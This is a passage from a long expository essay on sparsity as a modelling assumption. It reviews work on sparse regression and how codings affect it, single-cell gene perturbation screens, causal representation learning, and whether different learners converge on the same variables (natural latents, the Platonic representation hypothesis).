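| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Close to 100% |

Only the equation for murder rates was clearly sparse. The square of a state's income appeared in it 65% of the time, another predictor about 10% of the time, and the rest less often. For industrial production, the best equations used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but many different sets of 30 did almost as well.

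Giannone and colleagues call sparsity an "illusion" because a method that favors small equations tends to produce them. They found clearer patterns of sparsity when they looked only at low values of q. In simulations where all 100 predictors mattered, the lasso greatly underestimated that number because it set many small coefficients to zero, although together those predictors carried a lot of information. On real data, equations with at most five or ten predictors generally predicted new cases less accurately, except for murder rates.

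Fava and Lopes (2020) object in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the prior favors dense equations. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the datasets. The method included these columns 1.6% and 3.9% of the time in the murder data, but 71% and 48% of the time in the stock market data. When they replaced the prior's bell curve with a distribution that makes large coefficients more common, the number of predictors included more than half the time in the court rulings data fell from 106 to 30.

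This casts more doubt on the shares in the table than on the warning. A model makes almost the same predictions whether a coefficient is tiny or zero, so the data can hardly distinguish the two cases, and the shares depend on the prior. The finding that small equations predict less well doesn't depend on that distinction. Fava and Lopes also agree that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence.

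### Codings that shouldn't matter

Giannone and colleagues tested sparsity only in the original variables, because some change of variables can make any linear equation sparse. But even the original variables can be coded in more than one way. Suppose average income is 30 in the North, South and East and 34 in the West. If a regression uses the North as its baseline region, the coefficients for the South, East and West are 0, 0 and 4. If it uses the West, the coefficients for the other three regions are all −4. Least squares makes the same predictions either way, but the lasso penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 4 in the first case and 12 in the second.

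Centering has a similar effect. If a risk depends on (age − 40)², a modeler who subtracts 40 before squaring needs one coefficient besides the intercept, while one who uses age and age² needs two, because (age − 40)² = age² − 80 × age + 1,600.

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much such choices matter in three published studies. Each study estimates the effect of one treatment and uses a sparse method to choose among many control variables. In the most popular version, the lasso picks controls that predict the outcome and others that predict the treatment, and least squares then estimates the effect using both sets.

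One study asks whether legal abortion reduced crime in 48 US states. It has 303 controls, of which nine are redundant because the others already determine them. A researcher can drop any three of 24 controls, and any two of 49 in each of three further groups. That makes 2,024 × 1,176³, or about 3 × 10^12, equivalent codings. Kolesár and colleagues tried a random selection of them. They also varied the point at which they centered the variables before taking powers. For violent crime, they found:

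| Method | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, any of these codings | 0.006 | 0.755 |
| Sparse method, original coding | −0.160 | 0.112 |
| Sparse method, dropping different redundant controls | −0.216 to −0.109 | 0.118 to 0.093 |
| Sparse method, different centering points | −0.239 to 0.107 | 0.105 to 0.093 |

In the original estimate, a typical difference in abortion rates between states is associated with 16% less violent crime. This figure ranges from 11% to 22% depending on which redundant controls are dropped, and moving the centering point can reverse its sign.

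In a study of whether wartime deaths among white workers opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657 depending on the coding, a difference of more than three standard errors. In a study of moral values and voting, changing the baseline categories moved the estimates by at most half a standard error. These are differences between the most extreme results, so two typical codings would differ less. Still, a difference of two standard errors is often enough to make a clear finding inconclusive.

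Kolesár and colleagues also surveyed the 50 most cited empirical papers that cite these methods, 47 of which used them. In 76% of those 47, they couldn't tell from the text how the researchers had coded the controls.

### How rare sparse codings are

Kolesár and colleagues also calculated the chance that a random coding is sparse. They start with an outcome that depends on exactly one control, then rotate the controls at random, so that each new control mixes all the old ones. Up to a common scale, the new coefficients behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Bell curves seldom produce extreme values, so a few coefficients almost never dominate the rest. With p controls, the logarithm of the probability that the new coding is even approximately sparse is about

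−(p/4) × log p

With 50 controls, this gives a probability below 10^−21.

Nobody chooses a coding this way, and some other sets of codings give very different answers. If 47 of 50 professions have the same effect on income, a baseline profession chosen at random has a 94% chance of leaving only three nonzero coefficients. Now suppose the 50 categories are the ages from 20 to 69, with one effect for everyone under 40 and another for everyone 40 or older. Using any single age as the baseline leaves 20 or 30 nonzero coefficients, although one variable for "under 40" would be enough. If we instead sort the ages into random overlapping groups, the chance of a sparse coding shrinks exponentially as the number of ages grows.

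Sparse codings are rare, so a coding chosen for independent reasons is unlikely to be sparse by luck. If it does turn out to be sparse, its variables probably reflect something about the system. Finding a sparse coding after a search means little, because one always exists.

### Testing the assumption

Kolesár and colleagues developed two tests for datasets with fewer controls than observations. One compares the treatment effects estimated by least squares and by a sparse method. If the sparsity assumption is right, both methods estimate the same effect, but least squares is noisier. A gap too large for the extra noise to explain is evidence against sparsity. Economists who report a sparse estimate to check a least-squares one are therefore mistaken, because disagreement casts doubt on the sparse estimate instead.

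The other test compares the errors that remain after fitting. Suppose there are 500 observations with an error variance of 1, and 200 controls that are all irrelevant. Without the controls, the sum of squared errors is about 500. Including them lowers it to about 300 just by fitting noise. If the lasso drops nearly all the controls and the gap between the two sums is 300 rather than 200, some of the dropped controls must matter. Kolesár and colleagues ran this test on both the outcome equation and the treatment equation.

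The three studies cover seven outcomes, and at least one test rejected sparsity for six of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with three tests per outcome and a 5% false alarm rate for each test, because each of the six outcomes had at least one p-value below 0.5%. For five outcomes, no coding was found that passed every test.

A rejection doesn't mean that most controls matter. The theory behind the sparse methods requires the number of important controls to be small compared with √p / log p, where p is the total number of controls. For the 294 non-redundant controls in the abortion study, that value is about 3. It isn't an exact cutoff, but an equation with 30 important controls could fail the tests even though 90% of its coefficients were zero.

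Giannone and colleagues found their one sparse equation in almost the same murder-rate data that Kolesár and colleagues tested. The latter's test did not reject sparsity in the outcome equation, which predicts murder rates (p-value 43%), and this is consistent with the earlier finding. But their test rejected sparsity in the treatment equation, which predicts abortion rates (p-value 0.4%). A few controls may be enough to predict murder rates while many are needed to predict abortion rates, so sparsity in one equation does not guarantee sparsity in another.

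This probably also explains why the sparse estimate for violent crime seems so precise. If the error variance is constant, correctly assuming sparsity should reduce the standard error by roughly 30% in a dataset of this shape. The actual reduction was 85%, which suggests the lasso left out controls that help predict abortion rates. The least squares estimate is not much help either, since 0.006 with a standard error of 0.755 is compatible with almost any plausible effect.

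### Sparsity as a bet

The best-known defense of sparse methods is the advice of the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman to "bet on sparsity", which doesn't require claiming that the world is sparse. The lasso can find the coefficients that matter if there are few of them. No method can recover them all without a great deal of data if there are many, so researchers lose little by betting on sparsity. In the discussion of *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, Gelman compares this argument to Pascal's wager.

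Assuming sparsity is reasonable for identifying the important variables, but less so for making good predictions, because ridge regression can predict well when many variables matter without estimating any single coefficient accurately. Sparsity also isn't the only useful restriction. *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?* (Fan, Lou and Yu, 2022) combines a few hidden factors with a sparse set of individual predictors to test whether the sparse part is enough by itself.

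Gelman (2013) had already argued in a blog post that no coefficient in social science is really zero. For example, older people know more older people, and with enough data we would find that this tendency differs at least slightly between men and women. Gelman still uses sparse models because they are quick to compute, easy to understand and often more stable.

A reader replied that even randomized experiments assume some influences are exactly zero, and asked why we should believe in those zeros and not others. One answer is that experimenters create them. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, patients' incomes have no effect on who gets it, because the experimenter has replaced the mechanism that used to decide. This answer gives no reason to expect zeros where nobody has intervened.

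Kolesár and colleagues accept that researchers have to assume something when controls outnumber observations, because least squares then can't separate the controls' effects. But they ask for a reason why the chosen coding should be sparse. For professions, we might assume that there are only a few types, each with its own effect on income, or that every profession uses a mixture of a few skills whose effects add up. Both assumptions are simple, but they lead to different codings. A researcher could justify one of them with knowledge about work, but not with the order in which software lists the professions.

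### From coefficients to mechanisms

These studies provide less evidence about causal mechanisms than readers might expect from their titles. Dense equations are compatible with sparse interactions, as the example of the 100 indicators showed, and sparse equations aren't good evidence of simple mechanisms. The square of a state's income predicts murder rates, but it is hard to believe that it directly causes murders. Giannone and colleagues warn that such causal readings are mostly unwarranted. Neither study compares mechanisms across environments, so we can't tell from their results whether shifts are sparse or dense.

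The coding problem is also partly specific to regression. If region affects income, a causal graph has one arrow from region to income whichever region is the baseline. With the lasso, we count coefficients, and one arrow can correspond to many of them. But the graph avoids the problem only if we have already decided that region is one variable and not four.

Averaging over people can also make an equation dense. Another reader of Gelman's post suggested that each person may respond to only a few things, which differ between people and situations. If each of 1,000 voters cares about three of 50 issues, an equation for the total vote will probably have to include all 50.

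We can sometimes recover a sparse graph from dense data. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, study variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, some of them hidden. The inverse of the covariance matrix has a zero for every pair of variables that are independent given all the others. When we leave out the hidden variables, the matrix for the observed ones becomes

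(sparse matrix of direct links) − (low-rank matrix from the hidden variables)

The result is usually dense. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a learner can separate the two parts if each observed variable has few direct links and the hidden variables' influence is spread over many observed ones. The learner then knows which observed variables are directly linked and how many hidden variables there are.

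The learner still can't identify the hidden variables, because different mixtures of them produce the same low-rank matrix. Two learners could therefore agree on every link between the observed variables, and on the number of hidden variables, but disagree on what the hidden variables are.

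## Controlled experiments: how many variables respond when one thing is changed

We often can't tell from observational data what changed between two populations, but in an experiment we know where the change began. Suppose a biologist takes a dish of similar cells, picks half of them at random and switches off one gene in those. If the two halves later differ by more than chance would produce, switching off the gene caused the difference. A hidden common cause can't explain it, because only chance determined which cells the biologist picked.

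The mechanisms that an action changes are distinct from the variables that move as a result. If someone pushes the first of 100 dominoes in a row, all 100 fall, but the push changes only one mechanism. Every other domino still follows the same rule and falls when the one behind it does. So even if every variable responds, mechanism shifts and interactions may both be sparse. Small responses are more informative. If only three variables respond when we change X, then X directly affects at most three others, barring exact cancellations and effects too small to detect. If 1,000 respond, X might directly affect one of them or all of them.

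### Switching off genes one at a time

Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, ran this experiment on 9,866 genes, nearly all the active genes in a line of human leukemia cells. They used CRISPR interference, in which a short guide molecule leads a blocking protein to a chosen gene, and kept only cells whose guides targeted a single gene. Eight days later, they counted the RNA molecules in each cell to measure how active its genes were. They analyzed more than 2.5 million cells across this screen and two smaller ones, with a median of over 100 cells per targeted gene. The median target in the leukemia cells lost 85.5% of its activity.

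About 31% of the perturbations detectably changed the overall pattern of gene activity, compared with 1.9% of controls whose guides targeted no gene. In a separate gene-by-gene test, 30.5% of the perturbations changed the activity of more than ten genes. These shares are probably too low, because some guides barely reduced the activity of their target and a larger sample of cells would reveal smaller effects. Among perturbations of genes that cells need to grow, 86.6% had a detectable effect.

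In *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 5,247 perturbations whose targets were also among the measured genes. For 3.1% of ordered pairs, perturbing the first gene changed the activity of the second. That is an average of about 165 responding genes per perturbation, although a few genes affect far more and many have no detectable effect.

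The screen doesn't show how many of those 165 effects are direct. To study this, Aguirre and colleagues simulated 1,920 networks of 2,000 genes each and knocked out every gene in turn. Among effects that changed a gene's activity by more than about 0.7%, 98.5% were indirect, meaning they passed through at least one other gene.

Indirect effects can outnumber direct ones like this even if each one is unlikely. Suppose each of 2,000 genes has five direct regulators, giving 10,000 direct links among nearly 4 million ordered pairs. If 77% of the direct links and 13% of the other pairs produce a noticeable effect, there are 7,700 direct effects and over 500,000 indirect ones.

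Aguirre and colleagues built sparse links into their networks, so the simulations show that sparse links can produce widespread responses but not that real cells have sparse links. The 98.5% figure probably doesn't apply to the screen, because direct effects make up a larger share of the strongest effects, which a screen is most likely to detect.

In principle, we can work backwards from responses to direct links. If a matrix B lists the direct effects in a linear network, B² gives the effects that take two steps, B³ those that take three, and so on. As long as effects fade along the way, the total is

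B + B² + B³ + … = (I − B)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Anyone who knows all the total effects exactly can solve this for B. With noisy measurements, many different networks fit about equally well, so researchers usually add an assumption. Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network*, used a method called inverse sparse regression to infer a network among 788 genes from the same screen. Since the method favors networks with few links, its output can't tell us whether the real network has few.

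### What counts as changing one gene

Even a precise genetic tool doesn't always change only one mechanism. Replogle and colleagues found that about 7.5% of perturbations also reduced the activity of a neighboring gene.

Reducing the activity of *TTK*, a gene that helps cells divide their chromosomes correctly, creates another complication. In a second, noncancerous cell line, 76% of cells with reduced *TTK* activity had gained or lost chromosomal material, compared with 2% of unperturbed cells. A cell with an extra chromosome has extra copies of hundreds of genes. If a model leaves out the number of copies, the mechanisms for all those genes seem to change, as with the unrecorded air pollution in the earlier example.

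How varied the responses look also depends on which genes we measure. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, have a small genome of their own. When Replogle and colleagues disrupted different parts of the mitochondria, genes in the cell's nucleus mostly showed the same general stress response, but the 13 protein-coding genes in the mitochondria responded in distinctive ways. A classifier identified the disrupted part correctly 64% of the time using mitochondrial genes and 25% of the time using nuclear ones. Two biologists who measured different genes in the same cells could therefore disagree about whether these perturbations do one thing or several.

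### Traits that most genes affect

Geneticists see a similar spread of small effects in human traits. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants associated with a trait, such as height or a disease. In 2017, Boyle, Li and Pritchard noted that the variants for several traits were spread across the genome instead of clustering in genes with an obvious role. They proposed an *omnigenic* model, in which a limited number of core genes affect a trait fairly directly and most other active genes, called peripheral genes, affect it a little through the regulatory network. According to *Chargaff’s second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, the active genes in a relevant tissue outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to more than those of the core genes. If each peripheral gene has a fifth of the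 effect of a core gene, it contributes a twenty-fifth as much variance, but 100 of them contribute four times as much as the core gene.

*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a follow-up by proponents of the omnigenic model, argues that the complexity of diseases can't fully explain why so many genes matter. Diabetes, for example, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin, and each of these could have its own set of genes. But even relatively simple traits, such as the level of urate, can involve a huge number of variants.

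Others doubted that the proposal was new. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* traces the idea that many genes jointly produce continuous variation back to R. A. Fisher's 1918 work. In *Challenges in understanding common disease*, a geneticist says that researchers had known for years that common diseases involve many genes, and that this doesn't rule out effective treatment. Blood fats depend on many genes, but statins lower them and reduce the risk of heart disease.

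The omnigenic model is compatible with sparse interactions. If each gene directly affected five others and the routes never overlapped, one gene could reach 3,125 others in five steps. The model does make sparse shifts between people less plausible, because two unrelated people differ in many of these variants at once. The gene screen can't show whether the model is right, because a perturbation with no detectable effect on 100 cells could still have the kind of tiny effect the model predicts.

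### Models that assume sparse shifts in cells

Another way to test sparse shifts is to build them into a model of cells and see whether the model predicts better. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2022) does this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and then reconstructs the data from them. Each hidden variable is meant to represent a biological process. In the paper's model, sVAE+, a perturbation either shifts the average of a hidden variable or leaves it unchanged, and the prior makes a shift unlikely. With 100 perturbations, each has about a 1% prior chance of shifting any given hidden variable.

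On simulated cells with sparse shifts, sVAE+ recovered the hidden variables better than autoencoders that didn't assume sparsity. The hidden variables in real cells aren't known, so Lopez and colleagues took data from an experiment that had activated one or two genes at a time and measured how well the models fitted 30 perturbations left out of training. The average error score was 775.3 for sVAE+, 776.3 for an ordinary autoencoder and 777.9 for a similar model without sparsity. These differences are small, though larger than the variation between training runs. On new cells with familiar perturbations, the model without sparsity did slightly better.

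Lopez and colleagues also found that each perturbation affected several hidden variables, despite the prior. They acknowledge that sparsity may be a poor assumption when biologists measure cells hours or days after a perturbation, because feedback has had time to spread the effects to other processes.

They compared sVAE+ only with other autoencoders, but much simpler methods are hard to beat. To predict what happens when we activate two genes, we can add the changes that each causes alone, measured in logarithms. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models on pairs of genes from the same experiment, and all had larger errors than this additive rule. None of the seven assumed sparse shifts, but later comparisons included models that did.

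In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on single genes and had them predict pairs. The typical error was about 0.57 for sVAE+ and 0.46 for SAMS-VAE, a later model in which sparse shifts add up. Their own model, which separates the hidden variables that respond to perturbations from those that don't, did slightly better than SAMS-VAE. In a separate comparison, its error was 0.449 and the additive rule's was 0.442, but by one measure the additive rule explained much less of the variation between cells.

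In *PerturBench*, Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing sparsity itself. They rebuilt SAMS-VAE and removed the part that limits how many hidden variables each perturbation can shift. The table shows the results for pairs of genes, where a similarity of 1 means the predicted changes have exactly the right pattern.

| Model | Similarity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SAMS-VAE with sparse shifts | 0.45 | 0.084 |
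| Simplified SAMS-VAE without sparse shifts | 0.78 | 0.047 |
| Simple network that adds codes for cell and perturbation | 0.79 | 0.043 |
| Linear model | 0.60 | 0.057 |

This looks like evidence against sparse shifts, but Wu and colleagues also removed the model's assumptions about how perturbation effects are distributed, so we can't tell which removal helped. Their version of SAMS-VAE also wasn't an exact copy of the original. On a much larger dataset, the two versions performed about equally badly.

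*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute over how to score predictions as unresolved, noting that large pretrained models do better than simple baselines on some measures. So far, there is little evidence that assuming sparse shifts improves predictions about cells. The shifts may still be sparse, since a model could correctly assume sparsity and still find the wrong hidden variables.

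Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues detected a departure from the additive rule in only about 4% of cases, where each case is one measured gene under one pair of perturbations. So the effect of activating one gene usually depends little on whether another is active too. But this is true on a logarithmic scale, where the rule predicts that two perturbations that each double a gene's activity will together quadruple it. On the original scale, adding the two increases would only triple it, so the quadrupling would count as an interaction.

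### A machine with a known causal graph

Nobody knows the true causal graph of a cell, so when a method fails on cell data, it is hard to say why. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two machines whose causal graphs they know. One is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors. The other is a light tunnel with a colored lamp, two rotating polarizing filters, light sensors and a camera. A computer can set most of the variables, and Gamella and colleagues used physics and randomized experiments to determine which variables affect which sensors.

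The graph is still not complete, since some effects may be too weak to detect. In the light tunnel, some small extra lamps have a visible effect only when the main lamp is dim or the filters block most of its light. Experimenters can also change the graph by reprogramming the computer. In one setup of the wind tunnel, the computer adjusts the fans to keep the pressure constant, which adds an effect of pressure on fan power.

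Nastl and Hardt found that causal predictors had no practical advantage in social and health data, but an experiment with the light tunnel shows that they can have the advantage expected from theory, at least when the shifts are strong, targeted interventions. Gamella and colleagues predicted a sensor's reading from different sets of variables. A model that used only the lamp's color settings, which are the direct causes, had the most stable error across interventions. Models with additional variables did better on the original data but worse when someone interfered with those variables.

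In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) then used the light tunnel to test methods that look for hidden variables, in this case the red, green and blue levels of the lamp and the angles of the two filters. A network trained on their true values could recover all five from the images, so the images contained enough information. The researchers also ran each method on data from a simulator that imitates the tunnel without its noise.

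- *Contrastive learning* compares ordinary images with images taken after an intervention on one input at a time. On simulated images, its variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true inputs. On real images, the correlation was 0.29, and the causal graph changed from one training run to the next.
- *Multiview learning* looks for inputs that affect two kinds of measurement. It recovered the lamp's colors from the images and light sensors, but it failed to recover the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, although the angle sensors measure them almost directly. It had the same trouble with simulated data.
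- *CITRIS* uses a time series and a record of which input changed at each step. It failed to separate the inputs in both the real and the simulated data.

Contrastive learning probably failed because it assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the lamp flickers and the camera adds an amount of noise that depends on the filters. Noise can't be the main problem for the other two methods because they also failed without it. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and training that didn't find a good solution, but couldn't determine the exact cause.

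The experimenters chose how the inputs depended on one another and which inputs to change, so sparse shifts and independent mechanisms held by design, and these failures are not evidence against either. In the contrastive experiment, each intervention changed exactly one of five mechanisms, which is about as sparse as a shift can be, and the method still failed on real images. Sparse shifts may be enough to identify the right variables in theory without being enough for current algorithms to find them.

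### Which direction adapts faster

A learner that already has the variables could also use changes to tell cause from effect. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that the correct causal model should adapt faster than its rivals after an intervention because it has fewer mechanisms to update. Their experiments supported the prediction of faster adaptation. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models, and that most of the updating was in the parts that the intervention had changed.

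Le Priol and Bengio (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the correct causal model adapts much faster than the model with the arrow reversed when the cause's distribution changes, but the reversed model is sometimes faster when the mechanism for the effect changes. They argue that adaptation speed depends mainly on how far the model's parameters have to move.

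The earlier example of rain and wet pavement shows how this can happen. Rain falls on half of all nights, and the pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones. Suppose we store each probability p as its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and add up the squared changes in these values. We make two separate changes to the original setup. In the first, the chance of rain rises to 80%. In the second, someone installs a sprinkler, so the pavement is wet after 95% of rainy nights and 95% of dry ones.

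| What changes | Distance if rain causes wetness | Distance if wetness causes rain |
|---|---|---|
| More rain | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Sprinkler | 19.3 | 14.1 |

The sprinkler changes one factor of the causal factorization and both factors of the reverse one, so counting changed mechanisms gives the right direction. But the single causal factor changes a lot, with the chance of a wet pavement after a dry night rising from 20% to 95%. The two changes in the reverse model are smaller.

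These distances also depend on how the learner stores the probabilities. With ordinary probabilities instead of log-odds, the distances after more rain are 0.09 and 0.11, so the causal model's advantage nearly disappears. The sprinkler still favors the wrong direction. If one learner sees only changes in the weather, another sees only sprinklers, and both choose the model that adapts faster, they will draw the arrow in opposite directions.

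## Whether different learners find the same variables

Learners can disagree about the direction of an arrow, but several researchers expect them to find much the same high-level variables. The researchers' claims differ considerably in strength.

The broadest claim that different learners find the same variables is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a blog post that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that there are low-dimensional summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. Temperature is a good candidate, since it summarizes the motion of an enormous number of molecules. But "a wide variety" is vague, so it isn't clear how many exceptions would refute the hypothesis.

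*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one learner's hidden variable must be a function of another's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways. It suggests that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

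### When one learner's variable must appear in another's

Suppose each of two envelopes holds a card with a color and a number. The cards always have the same color, which is red or blue with equal chance, while the two numbers are random and unrelated. Call the cards X_1 and X_2, and let Λ be a hidden variable, or *latent*, that a learner uses to explain how they are related. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

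- *Mediation:* X_1 and X_2 are independent given Λ.
- *Redundancy:* either card alone is enough to determine Λ.

The color meets both conditions. Anyone who opens either envelope learns the color, and once we know the color, seeing one card gives us no more information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the cards and whose latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. For example, Bob might use the color together with the number on the first card, which is more than he needs but still includes the color. The result holds because a natural latent can be read off either card, so it is information the cards share, and Bob's latent has to account for everything they share.

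Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is a natural latent. Bob can use the whole first card as his latent, because once it is known, nothing about it is left to vary with the second card. He could equally use the second card. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be readable from either card alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two latents differ only in how their values are labeled.

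The theorem allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with a second batch of flips. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

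But a correlation isn't enough to produce a natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and the towns have the same weather on 90% of days. We can't infer anything about one town's weather with certainty from the other's, so only a constant meets the redundancy condition exactly, and a constant doesn't explain the correlation. If we use the first town's weather as the latent, someone who sees only the second town's weather is still missing 0.47 of the latent's 1 bit of information.

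Natural latents are more likely where each part contains many noisy signs of the same quantity. In a gas at equilibrium, even a small region has enough molecules to determine the temperature very precisely, and distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

### What Alice and Bob already share

For the theorem to apply, Alice and Bob must make the same predictions and divide the data into the same parts. Suppose Bob instead puts both colors in one list and both numbers in another. The two lists are unrelated, so he needs no latent to connect them, and the color is no longer a natural latent. The theorem then doesn't imply that Bob has a variable for color, even though he and Alice have the same data and make the same predictions.

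Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which works well for regions of a gas. This picture is less helpful for quantities without locations, such as inflation, and even in quantum physics the choice of parts can remain undetermined. The theorem is also about probabilities rather than interventions, so a variable that Alice and Bob can translate is not necessarily one that anyone can change by itself.

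In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) criticized an earlier stage of this work. They separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. They found that several key claims lacked theoretical support and doubted that the theory was a good way to find out whether learners converge.

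Wentworth largely accepted the criticism about theoretical support and conceded that constraints between distant parts need not be low-dimensional. For example, either of two copies of a novel determines the entire text, so their natural latent is the entire text rather than a summary of it.

The 2025 theorems are proved with error bounds, but they don't show that learners will use natural latents when these exist. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal arguments that they will. A system with limited bandwidth should tend to pass on the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, and a system that can't rely on any single input should track whatever every input reveals. When a natural latent exists, it fits both descriptions. These arguments are a good reason to expect some convergence, but only among learners under those constraints.

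### Agents that have to adapt

Some learners have to act as well as predict. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate the model.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose an agent bets on whether a pavement will be wet. It knows that with probability q nobody has interfered, and that otherwise somebody has covered the pavement and kept it dry. If an uncovered pavement is wet with probability p, an optimal agent bets on "wet" when q × p is more than one half. An agent that switches its bet at q = 0.625 must therefore be acting as if p were 0.8. With enough different interventions, we can work out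 the other probabilities the same way, and then the causal graph.

However, the theorem takes the variables as given and defines the shifts as interventions on them. It implies that two sufficiently robust agents will agree about the arrows between those variables, but it doesn't imply that they would have chosen the same variables. We should expect this if the available actions define causal structure.

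### Whether networks are becoming more alike

Wentworth and Lorell think concepts already largely converge in practice. Their evidence includes the study by Huh and colleagues and the human-interpretable structure that researchers find in neural networks. Later work has made both pieces of evidence look weaker.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models in this setup, which means that about 1.35 of the ten neighbors matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. More capable language models tended to have a higher overlap.

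Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size can inflate some measures of similarity. Larger networks represent each input with more numbers, which raises some scores even for unrelated networks when only 1,024 inputs are used. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 30-layer network gives 360 chances of a high score.

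To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the scores and measured how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for *centered kernel alignment*, a measure based on all the distances at once, but left it near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but found little evidence of convergence on the distances.

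Koepke and colleagues doubt that different models converge even on which items are nearest neighbors. Among only 1,024 images, two models may give the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbor in a vision model might be another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbor of its caption in a language model might be a caption about the same make of car. When they searched 15 million images instead of 1,024, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed roughly constant when they compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead, so the models' representations share broad categories but not fine distinctions.

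Matching a fixed number of neighbors is harder in a larger collection, so some decline is unsurprising. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the collapse at least partly to this. But Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test can't fully explain why pairs with one of each did so much worse.

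Missing detail in the captions explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a different set of images, and the agreement between language and vision models stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances, that agreement reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models.

Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' conclusion about distances. They show that correcting the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected scores trended in the original direction. They consider convergence of distances an open question.

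*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks converge on relations between inputs but not on exact distances. Part of its evidence comes from *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, which could reveal agreement about the overall layout. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbor, so most of this evidence repeats what neighbor overlap had already shown.

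### The same distances with different variables

Two networks can match perfectly on the distances between states and still use different variables. In the example of the two weights on springs, changing from positions to normal modes is a rotation combined with a reflection, so it preserves the distance between any two states of the system. A network that stored the positions and one that stored the modes would therefore get perfect scores on every measure in the last section, yet different changes to the springs would be sparse in each network's variables.

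These measures ignore rotations because a network can rotate its internal variables in one layer and undo the rotation in the next. This makes them unsuitable for testing whether learners find the same variables, which requires a method that picks out individual directions inside a network.

### Sparse autoencoders with different starting points

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each state of the larger network as a weighted sum of a few of them. Sparsity here means that few features are active at once, not that mechanisms have few inputs or that few mechanisms change.

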